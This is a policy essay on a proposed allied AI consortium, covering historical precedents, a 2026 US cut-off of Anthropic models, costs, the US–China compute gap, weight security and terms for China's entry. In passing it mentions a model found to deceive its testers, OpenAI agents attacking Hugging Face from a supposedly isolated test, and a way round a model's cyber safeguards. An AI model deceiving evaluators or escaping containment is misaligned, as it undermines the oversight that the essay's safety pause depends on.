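However, because the United States was paying for most of the production, Britain had already agreed to let the president set the terms on which it shared any industrial or commercial benefits after the war. Arneson quotes this clause at the start of his account in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum. Churchill obtained a broader promise in a note of September 1944, in which he and Roosevelt agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue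 after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it.

Roosevelt died the following April. The American officials responsible for atomic policy had no authenticated copy of the 1944 note, so the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy. Congress meanwhile spent nearly a year drafting a law on atomic energy. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should control the technology. Truman signed the resulting McMahon Act on 1 August 1946. It put civilians in charge and made it a crime to pass most atomic information to other countries, with no exception for Britain or Canada. The wartime agreements were secret, and few members of Congress knew of them.

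Britain still had some leverage, because the two governments had bought uranium jointly during the war. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto over the use of the bomb and much of its claim to the ore for a limited exchange of information. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) relaxed the law slightly by letting the government share certain restricted data with other nations. By then Britain had decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Close cooperation did not resume until 1958.

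Britain and Canada had a written promise and seats on a committee, but the promise came from a president and the plants were in the United States. A public treaty with the Senate's consent would be a stronger basis for an AI consortium. Congress could still override it, because American courts generally apply a later Act of Congress over an earlier treaty when the two conflict. The treaty would still bind the United States under international law, but that would not restore the allies' access to the laboratory.

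### The Fable 5 cut-off of June 2026

A more recent case involved customers instead of partners. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department used its national security powers over exports. Those powers can apply to people inside the United States because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export.

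Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown, but the company said it had no other way to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its account of whom the order covered, which matters most to allies, agrees with the press reports. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before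 the launch, but the order as Anthropic described it made no exception for British users.

The cut-off was short. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig still called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls against foreign access to frontier models, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

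Leicht argues that the government was concerned with cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it could use at short notice. He thinks it never seriously considered the effect on allies. The McMahon Act also grew out of a domestic argument. If Leicht is right, a consortium that protected its members only against a hostile American government would miss the more likely danger that Washington forgets its promises abroad while dealing with an urgent problem at home.

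The comparison is imperfect because foreign users of Fable 5 were customers with no share in the model, whereas Britain and Canada had helped to build the bomb. But Forethought wants its consortium to hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all of which are subject to American law. A similar order to that company could cut off the project's foreign researchers from a model that their own governments partly owned.

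Kill switches and split keys would be the wrong protection against this, because they can stop the United States from using the model, but the allies would want to keep using it themselves. It would help if the project sent the finished weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, as Belfield suggests. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations abroad, under inspection. But every extra copy would be another target for thieves. The United States could also refuse to send the next model, and if AI was improving quickly, the allies' copies would soon be out of date.

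## Pooling resources and keeping a lead

States would put up with shared votes and split keys only if the consortium offered something they could not get elsewhere. Whether it does depends on its lead, the time a rival would need to match its best model. The lead also limits how long the project can pause for safety work.

The project has to stay ahead of every other developer, including any that work in secret, for safety. To attract members, it also has to stay ahead of the best model a state can get without joining. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. A state outside the consortium might therefore get, for free, a model as good as the one members had four months earlier.

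### Belfield's five phases

Belfield wants the project to grow in five phases. In the first, the governments agree on funding, sites and private partners, and order the chips. Companies would already have bought the current generation, so the project would promise to buy the next one before anyone had made it. Economists call this an advance market commitment, and governments have used it to encourage vaccine development. Ordering early also suits governments, which buy more slowly than companies.

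In the second phase, the project builds a cluster with those chips and trains one frontier model. This pilot is meant to show that the members can work together, and to set an example by assessing risks before the training run and testing the model during and after it. The cluster would need protection against foreign intelligence services from the start.

If the pilot succeeds, the third phase repeats it with newer chips and a larger budget. Belfield takes this approach from CERN, whose members paid for one accelerator at a time. He expects a decision about the next step every one or two years, so no government would have to commit the full sum up front.

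The fourth phase brings in the companies. Belfield would leave them free to train frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their newest products to the project first, or only to the project, for a fixed period. Others could buy each generation once the project had moved on to the next. A company could join the project, train smaller models or build on the project's models. Belfield estimates that this would reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

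The last phase is the arms-control agreements with China. Belfield thinks the gradual growth in spending would itself reassure Beijing, because no member could easily hide a second project as large as the one they were all paying for.

A serious drawback of this order is that the project could not pause before the fourth phase without letting its closest competitors, American companies with the same chips, overtake it. The pilot and the larger run would each take one or two years, so the project would have no room to pause for its first two to four years. Forethought's treaty would avoid the wait by immediately banning members from frontier training outside the project, but the companies would then have to make their largest concession before the project had achieved much.

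### What the F-35 cost

Belfield compares the expense with that of the F-35 fighter. He puts the fighter's initial research and development at $400 billion, about the cost of a data centre for a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which he thought possible by 2030. That figure is too high for development alone. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the 2012 estimate for the entire acquisition, including thousands of aircraft, as $395.7 billion, of which $55.2 billion was for development.

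By August 2026 the estimated cost of developing the F-35 had risen to $106.6 billion, out of $536.2 billion for acquisition, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*. Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expects to spend $1.93 trillion over the aircraft's life, but that includes fuel and staff for about six decades.

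The correction weakens the comparison. Most of the money for the F-35 buys aircraft, and a government can order fewer of them if the programme disappoints. An AI project has to pay for its cluster before it has a model. The F-35 therefore shows that allies can share a very expensive programme, but it is not a precedent for spending $400 billion on development.

The programme's delays have continued too. GAO found that all 110 aircraft the manufacturer completed in 2024 were delivered late, by an average of 238 days. A delay that long could erase a consortium's entire lead.

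### Whether governments could pay for larger training runs

Companies already spend on this scale. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, more than the Pentagon expects to pay for its whole F-35 fleet and nearly seven times what the aircraft cost to develop. Not all of that goes to AI, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

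The cost of Forethought's larger training runs would depend on which forecast is right. The table shows three cost forecasts, each multiplied by three and by ten, assuming that cost rises in proportion to compute.

| Forecast of the largest run | Without the project | Three times larger | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues, for 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20 billion | $66 billion |
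| Belfield, for about 2030 | $10 billion to $100 billion | $30 billion to $300 billion | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Forethought, for the end of the decade | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | $10 trillion |

The estimates may differ partly because some count only the run and others count the whole cluster. A run occupies a cluster for a few months, after which the owner can use the machines for something else. Belfield says building the cluster usually costs about ten times as much as the run, so Forethought's $1 trillion looks more like his price for a cluster. If the lowest forecast is right, a group of rich governments could pay for even the tenfold run. If the highest is right, the threefold run would cost as much as four years of capital spending by the four companies. Forethought doubts that governments would raise $1 trillion for a single project, so it wants the larger runs to start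 soon, while they are still affordable.

Governments can borrow such sums in a crisis. Belfield points to the world wars and, to a lesser extent, the pandemic. But American governments have repeatedly refused to borrow trillions for clean energy, instead using limited public funds to attract private investment. He expects them to treat AI the same way, so most of the money would come from companies and large investors.

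The project would need chips as well as money. Belfield's cluster for 2030 needs 10 to 30 million H100-class chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total shipments in 2026 will be equivalent to 23 million H100s. The project would have to order chips years ahead or take over chips that companies already have. Taking over existing chips is plausible because much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. These companies rent much of their compute to customers. A government could also help with electricity by commissioning power plants or waiving environmental rules.

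The extra compute would save a fair amount of time. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the largest training runs grow at the same rate, companies would otherwise need about 14 months to reach a run three times larger, and two and a half years to reach one ten times larger. If training runs grow faster, the extra compute would save less time.

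By the same calculation, a project that trains next year's model today also brings next year's dangers forward. Forethought accepts this because it would rather have AGI sooner under a developer that can stop than later under several that can't. That tradeoff makes sense only if the project actually stops when it needs to.

### How far behind China is

The answer depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and related pages give three quite different pictures.

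| Measure | United States | China | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has gone since 2022 | 72% of the world total | About 10%, including Chinese-made chips | Who rents the chips |
| Best released model since 2023 | Always at the frontier | 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 | Models that developers keep to themselves |
| Chip output in 2026, in H100 equivalents | Nvidia: 23 million | Huawei: 880,000 | Other makers, and how well the chips work in practice |

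The United States hosts about seven times as much compute as China. China's share is even smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Both counts are uncertain because China reveals little about its computing sites, and US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

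Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, but the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers use in foreign data centres, which November's American rule on remote access targets.

A frontier training run also needs many chips in one place or a few linked places. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger*, partly from satellite images of cooling towers, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

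Pooling with allies would do little to widen this gap. The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* puts the EU's share of world compute at about 5%. The allies matter more for their hold over future supply.

**Models.** The seven-month lag comes from an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into a single score. The index includes only models that have been scored, so American or Chinese companies could be further ahead with unreleased models. Converting scores into months is also imprecise. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by eight points. Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year, which would make that gap about seven months, but the measured delay is four months.

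Other comparisons make the race look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models. That percentage cannot be converted into a lead in time, and a few points may be hard to gain near the top of a test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in July on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind two American models. On the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12.

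The American advantage is greatest in chip output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6% even on generous assumptions. Some of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, that figure could stay at around 1% until 2028.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other chipmakers in both China and America. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. The estimates compare the chips' theoretical computing speed, which favors Huawei because its software is less mature. But Huawei's best chip may match Nvidia's on memory speed per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of work.

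China can also use chips it does not make. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The lead in chip output therefore helps the consortium only as long as the United States does not sell the chips to China.

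At the present growth in chip sales, compute takes a little over two years to grow sevenfold. If compute alone determined the gap, Chinese models would be about two years behind, but they are seven months behind. One explanation is that American companies divide their chips among several competing laboratories and many other customers, which a consortium could change. Another is that Chinese developers get more out of fewer chips or learn a great deal from the leaders, in which case more chips would not help the consortium much.

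### How a lead leaks

A rival can take four things from the leader, and they save it different amounts of work.

**Weights.** Stealing the weights saves a rival the most work, but the thief does not get the data and code that produced the model.

A rival can send a model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, a technique called distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original but far cheaper to make. This is a problem for the consortium because Forethought proposes rewarding non-members in good standing with cheap access to the consortium's models. The consortium could limit each customer's usage, verify customers' identities and keep its newest models for internal work, but each of these measures would make good standing less attractive.

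A paper that explains a better training method saves its readers the failed experiments that led to it. The project could stop publishing, but outside safety researchers would then find it harder to check its work, and rivals could still make the same discovery on their own.

**Staff.** Researchers remember which ideas worked and can take that knowledge to a new employer without copying any files. Good pay and vetting reduce this risk, but a democracy can't easily forbid people to leave.

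Chips are the only advantage that none of these affects much, so a lead based on compute should last longer than one based on better methods.

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Each level describes the attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
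|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The consortium would need level 4 or 5, since it would be a priority target for Chinese intelligence. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached level 3. The companies may have improved in the two years since, but this July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to be isolated. A company that can't contain its agents may also have trouble protecting its model weights.

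Belfield doubts that companies would adopt level 4 or 5 unless governments required all of them to. The rules would slow research and drive away staff. Some would also be illegal, since American companies generally may not reject non-citizens unless the government tells them to. A national or allied project could impose such rules, but this would use up part of its lead.

Whether more members would mean more leaks depends on what each member holds. If, for illustration, each state with a full copy of the weights had an independent 3% chance of losing it in a given year, the annual risk of a loss would be 3% with one such state and about 24% with nine. But if eight of the nine only vote and use the model through a remote connection, they have no copy to lose. The risk they add then comes mainly from their citizens on the staff, and keeping allies out would remove only some of the risk from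 insiders. Besides Fuchs, the atomic spies included Americans such as the Rosenbergs.

The comparison with today's companies is more favourable. If the consortium absorbed four laboratories, a thief would have one well-guarded target instead of four weaker ones. But a successful theft would be worse, because the stolen model would be further ahead of everything else.

### What a six-month lead would allow

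Suppose the project has a six-month lead over China and finds that its newest model deceives its testers. It stops all work on stronger models to look for a fix, while China continues at the same pace. The lead would be gone after six months, so the project can pause for at most four months if it wants to restart with a two-month lead.

It could also slow down instead of stopping. At half speed, it would lose half a month of its lead each month and could continue for eight months before its lead fell to two months. If China sped up by half, perhaps because it had noticed the pause, a complete halt could last only two months and three weeks.

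These periods are short compared with the extra year or two of safety work Amodei wants. To stop for a year and keep a two-month margin, the project would need a 14-month lead, which equals the longest Chinese lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023. With the average lag of seven months, it could stop for five months.

Suppose Chinese spies steal the weights at the end of the second month. The project has made no progress since the pause began, so China has the same model and the project's remaining four-month lead disappears. If the project notices at once, it has to choose between ending the pause after only two months and letting China move ahead.

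The project may not notice the theft. If so, it restarts after four months, believing it is still two months ahead. By then, China has had two months to improve the stolen model. China is two months ahead if it worked as fast as the project would have, or one month ahead if the shortage of chips halved its speed. It might also need several weeks to get the model running on its own hardware.

After the theft, the project would still have several times as much compute as China, so it could run more copies of the model and train a successor sooner. That would give it a good chance of regaining the lead, but only if it ended the pause. Meanwhile, the deceptive model would be running in China without the remedy that the project had paused to find. To get more time for safety, the project would need China to pause as well.

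## Setting the terms on which rivals may join

If the consortium needs China to pause, it has to offer something in return. That offer would be an entry clause in the treaty. The clause's drafters must settle who decides on an application, what the applicant gives up and receives, when it may apply, and how the members check that it complies. Of the five proposals, Forethought's draft covers these points in the most detail. Under it, a country can join as a member or stay outside "in good standing".

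### What good standing and membership involve

| | Non-member in good standing | Member that joins later |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | Only with the project's permission | Only with the project's approval and under its oversight |
| Attacks on members | Forbidden, including cyberattacks | No separate rule |
| Contribution | None | Money, services or products |
| Models | Paid access to those the project opens to outsiders | The same |
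| Trade in AI products | Allowed | Allowed |
| Frontier chips | No right to buy | Right to buy |
| Profits | A share from the equity reserved for states in good standing | The same, plus a return on its investment |
| Sovereignty | A promise not to use AI to violate it | The same |
| Votes | Unclear | In proportion to equity |

States that lose good standing lose all of these benefits, and the members stop AI-related trade with them.

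The right to buy frontier chips, which the draft describes as H100s or better, is one of the main advantages of membership. That right is worth less while the United States is willing to license H200 sales to China, because China may then be able to buy some of the chips the draft reserves for members without joining.

Excluding a willing applicant is a major decision, so opponents need two thirds of the votes to keep it out. Ruling on whether a country is in good standing also takes two thirds, but Forethought does not explain what happens if neither side gets that many. A country with a third of the members against it might be left without a status.

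The conditions for good standing also have no starting date. Several of the proposed founders, including the United States, Britain and Japan, have publicly accused Chinese state hackers of attacking them. Read literally, the draft would disqualify China before it could apply. The founders could fix this by counting only what a country does after the treaty takes effect.

Beijing would also want to know who could change the limit on training. The project may adjust the limit as algorithms improve. Such adjustments are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could apparently lower the limit by itself.

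The draft offers later members their equity in stages but gives no dates or prices, so the founders could delay a sale without voting to exclude anyone. It also leaves out how inspectors would confirm that a country had kept to the limit. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) divide this kind of checking into establishing what the known AI systems can do and ruling out undeclared ones. Both tasks are difficult, especially if the developer wants to keep its methods secret.

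Belfield describes two technical aids. An auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the work. The delay in a chip's reply could also show roughly where the chip was, since signals take longer to travel further. Neither method would find chips the auditor did not know about, such as smuggled Nvidia chips or unregistered Huawei ones. Inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres even if China chose good standing and had no part in running the project.

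### How many votes China could get

Forethought does not calculate China's possible share, so the figures below are calculated from its division of the equity, assuming that every country is in good standing and all equity carries votes.

| China's choice | China's own share | With the whole 10% reserve on its side |
|---|---|---|
| Stays outside in good standing | 0.9% | 10% |
| Joins and buys half of the equity on sale | 12.4% | 21.5% |
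| Joins and buys all 23% | 23.9% | 33% |

China's 0.9% comes almost entirely from the half of the reserve that the draft divides by population. China and its supporters would need more than a third of the votes to block a major decision. Even if China bought everything on sale and had the support of everyone holding votes from the reserve, they would be about a third of a percentage point short. The shortfall would be larger if the founders also received their portions of the reserve, which total about 0.7 percentage points.

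China would need only one ally among the founders to close the gap. The eight founders other than the United States hold 15% between them, an average of 1.9% each. South Korea or Germany, for example, might side with China on a particular vote in return for better trade terms.

China could not vote for its own admission, because it would have to join before it could buy votes. The United States and the other founders together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to keep China out even if all other voters wanted it in. Their majority would be even larger before the project sold any equity to later members.

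A large stake would also be expensive. If later members paid the same price as the founders, the 23% stake in a trillion-dollar project would cost about $256 billion. This is more than 23% of the total because nobody pays for the reserve. For that money China would get a large part of the profits but no veto, and the United States could still make ordinary decisions alone.

Justen, in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, distinguishes between sharing benefits and sharing power. Benefits such as money and monitored access to models leave the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, while a veto over a model's release or a copy of its weights shifts it. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI, because the United States could break the agreement later and leave China with little in return. By this distinction, the draft offers China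 many benefits but very little power.

### Why China might not believe the offer

China would have the same commitment problem with the consortium as the allies have with Washington. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how such a problem can stop two governments from making a deal that both would prefer to a fight, even if they understand each other's motives perfectly.

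Suppose Chinese racing and espionage would do the consortium 20 units of harm a year (the numbers here are invented). The consortium would then gain by giving China benefits worth up to 20 units a year to cooperate. If two years later the consortium was so far ahead that China could do it only 2 units of harm a year, nothing but its promise would make it give more than 2. A Chinese government that gave up its own programme for a promised 15 units a year should therefore expect 15 for two years and 2 after that.

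The consortium could try to make up for this with a large payment at the start, but there is a limit to what it can hand over at once. Fearon shows this in a model where two states divide a prize in every period. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on. War would cost the declining state c, and both states value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. Even if the rising state gave up the whole of the first period's prize, the declining state would do better to attack whenever

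δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

A declining state attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power relative to the harm a war would do to it. It fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. For China, that peace might mean joining the consortium on whatever terms the founders then chose.

The founders have the opposite worry, because some of what they might offer would make China stronger. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give Stalin a few small islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns expected him to use the islands to demand more, and their refusal led to war. Chips and model weights pose a similar problem, because a rival that received them could bargain harder next time.

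How serious this is depends on how far ahead the consortium could get, and how fast. Powell (2006) traces several of Fearon's cases to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, thinks a country that alone developed AI far beyond human ability would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, after which no treaty could restrain it. Patell and Guest are less sure that such an advantage is possible, partly because the leader would still have to survive nuclear retaliation. They add that China might expect to catch up eventually. In that case, a promise would be much easier to believe because it would only have to hold until China caught up.

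### Remedies for the commitment problem

The founders could let an entrant such as China vest its full equity share on the day it joined, so that they could not reduce the share later as China's bargaining position weakened. But equity is a claim on future profits, and a government prepared to break the treaty could also refuse to pay them. Cash in advance would be safer for China, although Patell and Guest point out that a sum that looks enormous today might look trivial in an economy transformed by AI.

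Sacrifices made to show peaceful intentions would prove even less. A peaceful government would make them to avoid a war, but so would one that planned to dominate its rivals later, because it would first need to get through the dangerous period. Intentions also change. Even if Beijing trusted the American president who signed the treaty, it could not know who would hold the office when the project succeeded.

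China could demand access to the kill switch that Forethought proposes for the founders. This would let China punish a broken promise, but also stop the project whenever it wanted time to catch up. Collateral would be harder to abuse. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips would never have to be returned, because the Americans could keep using them.

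The difficulty is choosing how many chips to send. Too few would not deter a government that expected to dominate the world, and Congress would never agree to send enough. An American force might also capture the site, though it would have to do so just as it attacked the rival, before the host could react.

The founders could also write into the model's specification that it must refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Delaney thinks such a model would be a strong remedy if it worked. Patell and Guest explain that it might not, because users regularly get round a model's refusals and anyone with the weights can remove them cheaply by further training. The model might also help to invent an ordinary weapon, or build a successor without the restriction. China would have to verify that none of this had happened.

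The most promising remedy is to admit China before the lead becomes decisive. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney argues that the size of the capability gap matters more than who reaches a given level first. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would probably remain a great power, and both sides could still hurt each other enough to make a bargain worth keeping. Justen suggests small, reversible steps for such a deal. For example, China might halt its frontier programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the Americans cheated.

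That option would lose value as the project advanced, because a programme paused for two years would restart at least two years behind. To keep the gap small, the consortium would have to slow down too or share its progress with China. Either would reduce the lead that the founders wanted. The four-step plan admits China last, when China has the least reason to trust the founders, even though they have the most to offer by then.

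### Members who leave with what they were given

O'Keefe's warning about states that defect with shared chips or weights has a nuclear precedent. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

Forethought's draft has no rules for leaving. A departing member would presumably keep the frontier chips it had bought, and might keep its equity. Belfield argues that chips improve so quickly that a hoard of old ones soon becomes uncompetitive, so a state has to keep buying to stay at the frontier. This makes a slow defection less worrying, but a state that left just before AGI would need its chips for only a few months.

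The members could limit the damage by sharing only what they can take back, such as remote access to models, or chips that stop working unless their permission is regularly renewed. Justen lists further limits, such as sharing only models that are one to three generations old, sharing narrow models for medicine or logistics, and providing slower access.

Each of these protects the founders but makes their own promise less believable. If they can switch off a model when China defects, they can also do so when they no longer need China. A benefit China could keep, such as a copy of the weights, would reassure it fully but would also be the most useful thing to defect with. The founders could combine hard-to-revoke payments that do little for AI development with revocable access to everything else. China would then have firm assurances about its income but weak ones about its security, which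 it would probably care about more.

### What excluded powers did in earlier cases

O'Keefe expects that his club might at first resemble CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to communist countries during the Cold War. CoCom had no terms on which the Soviet Union could join, and the Soviets turned to copying. In the late 1960s they decided to base their main family of computers on IBM's System/360, and their intelligence officers collected Western designs on a large scale. They also bought from firms that broke the rules, including Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which supplied equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers in the early 1980s. Soviet computing still fell further behind, though central planning was probably as much to blame as the embargo.

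CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia then became a founding member of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. The new Russian government wanted Western trade and a place in Western institutions. In return for American support, it promised in 1995 to stop selling arms to Iran once its existing contracts ended. It withdrew the promise in 2000 but kept its seat, which gives it the power to block new controls. An AI consortium would need a way to suspend a member whose policy changed, as well as a test for admitting it.

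China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until March 1992, although it could have joined earlier without giving up its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had agreed in 1957 to help China build a bomb, but refused two years later to supply a sample weapon and withdrew its experts in 1960. China continued alone and tested a bomb in October 1964. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested before 1967. China qualified, but criticised the treaty as discriminatory. By 1992 it wanted to end its diplomatic isolation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and France, the other recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, had announced that it would join.

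India tested a nuclear device too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has never joined. Belfield expects states to complain, as India did about the treaty, that his chip agreement lets only some countries have a dangerous capability. The treaty's cut-off date also rewarded countries that had hurried to test. Justen sees the same danger for AI, where a state that expected compensation for slowing down might first speed up to get more.

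China's entry into the World Trade Organization is the best example of China accepting terms that others wrote. China applied in 1986 to rejoin the WTO's predecessor and joined the WTO in December 2001. It cut tariffs, opened markets and accepted special restrictions. For 12 years, other members could limit sudden increases in imports from China under a rule that applied to no other member, and for 15 years they could use a harsher method to calculate some duties on Chinese goods.

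China accepted the WTO's terms because it could not build a substitute for American and European customers, and because reformers in Beijing wanted outside pressure on state companies. Joining also made normal American tariffs on Chinese goods harder to revoke. Until then the president had to renew them every year, and Congress could object. Congress agreed to make them permanent once China joined. China's special burdens had end dates and it had the same formal rights as other members, whereas later members of the AI consortium would have fewer rights than the founders for as long as the interim treaty lasted. Taiwan joined the WTO three weeks after China, as a customs territory under the short name "Chinese Taipei", so Forethought's wording has a precedent that Beijing has accepted.

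The United States has worked with Russia on a space station but shut out China. It was already planning the station with Europe, Japan and Canada when it invited Russia to join in 1993. Russia had long experience of running stations, and Washington wanted Russian rocket engineers to have work at home so that they would not sell their skills abroad. The two countries came to depend on each other's equipment. Russian engines helped to keep the International Space Station in orbit, and American solar panels supplied much of its electricity. They kept running it together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 because neither could easily do so without the other. An AI consortium could try to copy this arrangement by giving China responsibility for something essential, but the founders would then have to accept a real Chinese veto.

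China never became a partner in the International Space Station, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working with China bilaterally without special approval. China completed its own station, Tiangong, in 2022, and has since opened it to foreign experiments and agreed to train Pakistani astronauts. Beijing had approved a programme leading to a space station in September 1992, before the invitation to Russia, so exclusion did not start the Chinese effort, but it left China with no alternative to finishing its own station. That took three decades, during which China could make or buy most of what it needed. The consortium's founders would have a much tighter hold on chips and would need it to last only until AGI, but nobody knows how long that will be.

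## Whether China would accept junior membership

No allied consortium exists, so the Chinese government has never had to say whether it would accept junior membership in return for chips, models and income. It has said a good deal about who should govern AI, however, and this year it founded its own international organisation.

### China's own organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the same day the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan's 13 points cover computing infrastructure, open-source software, technical standards and tests for AI risks, and treat the United Nations as the main forum. The plan includes no limit on training runs and no joint laboratory.

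The plan followed Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, under which all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Taken literally, that principle rules out a club whose founders have special rights. It also conflicts with a ban on frontier training outside one project.

Twenty-nine states signed the WAICO treaty on 16 July 2026. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists eight more that joined soon afterwards. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and they include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran. None belongs to the G7 or the EU. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres,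 came to Shanghai and said every nation needed a seat at the table.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO treaty article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI and is meant to match suppliers with buyers, train people, align standards and encourage open-source work. Any state may apply. Members decide by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision against China's wishes. China has given itself one vote and no veto, whereas Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes. As host, and probably the main supplier of technology, China will still have far more influence than its single vote gives it.

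The organisation is barely running. China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of 38 founding members to approve it. The treaty needs three ratifications to take effect. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date it takes effect, but that is also the date of Russia's own decree, and the site may have confused the two.

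An allied consortium could give China advanced chips, which it is short of and WAICO can't supply. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran used the first WAICO summit to call for fair and affordable access to computing power and models. Beijing's pledges are more modest than what Iran requested and include 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

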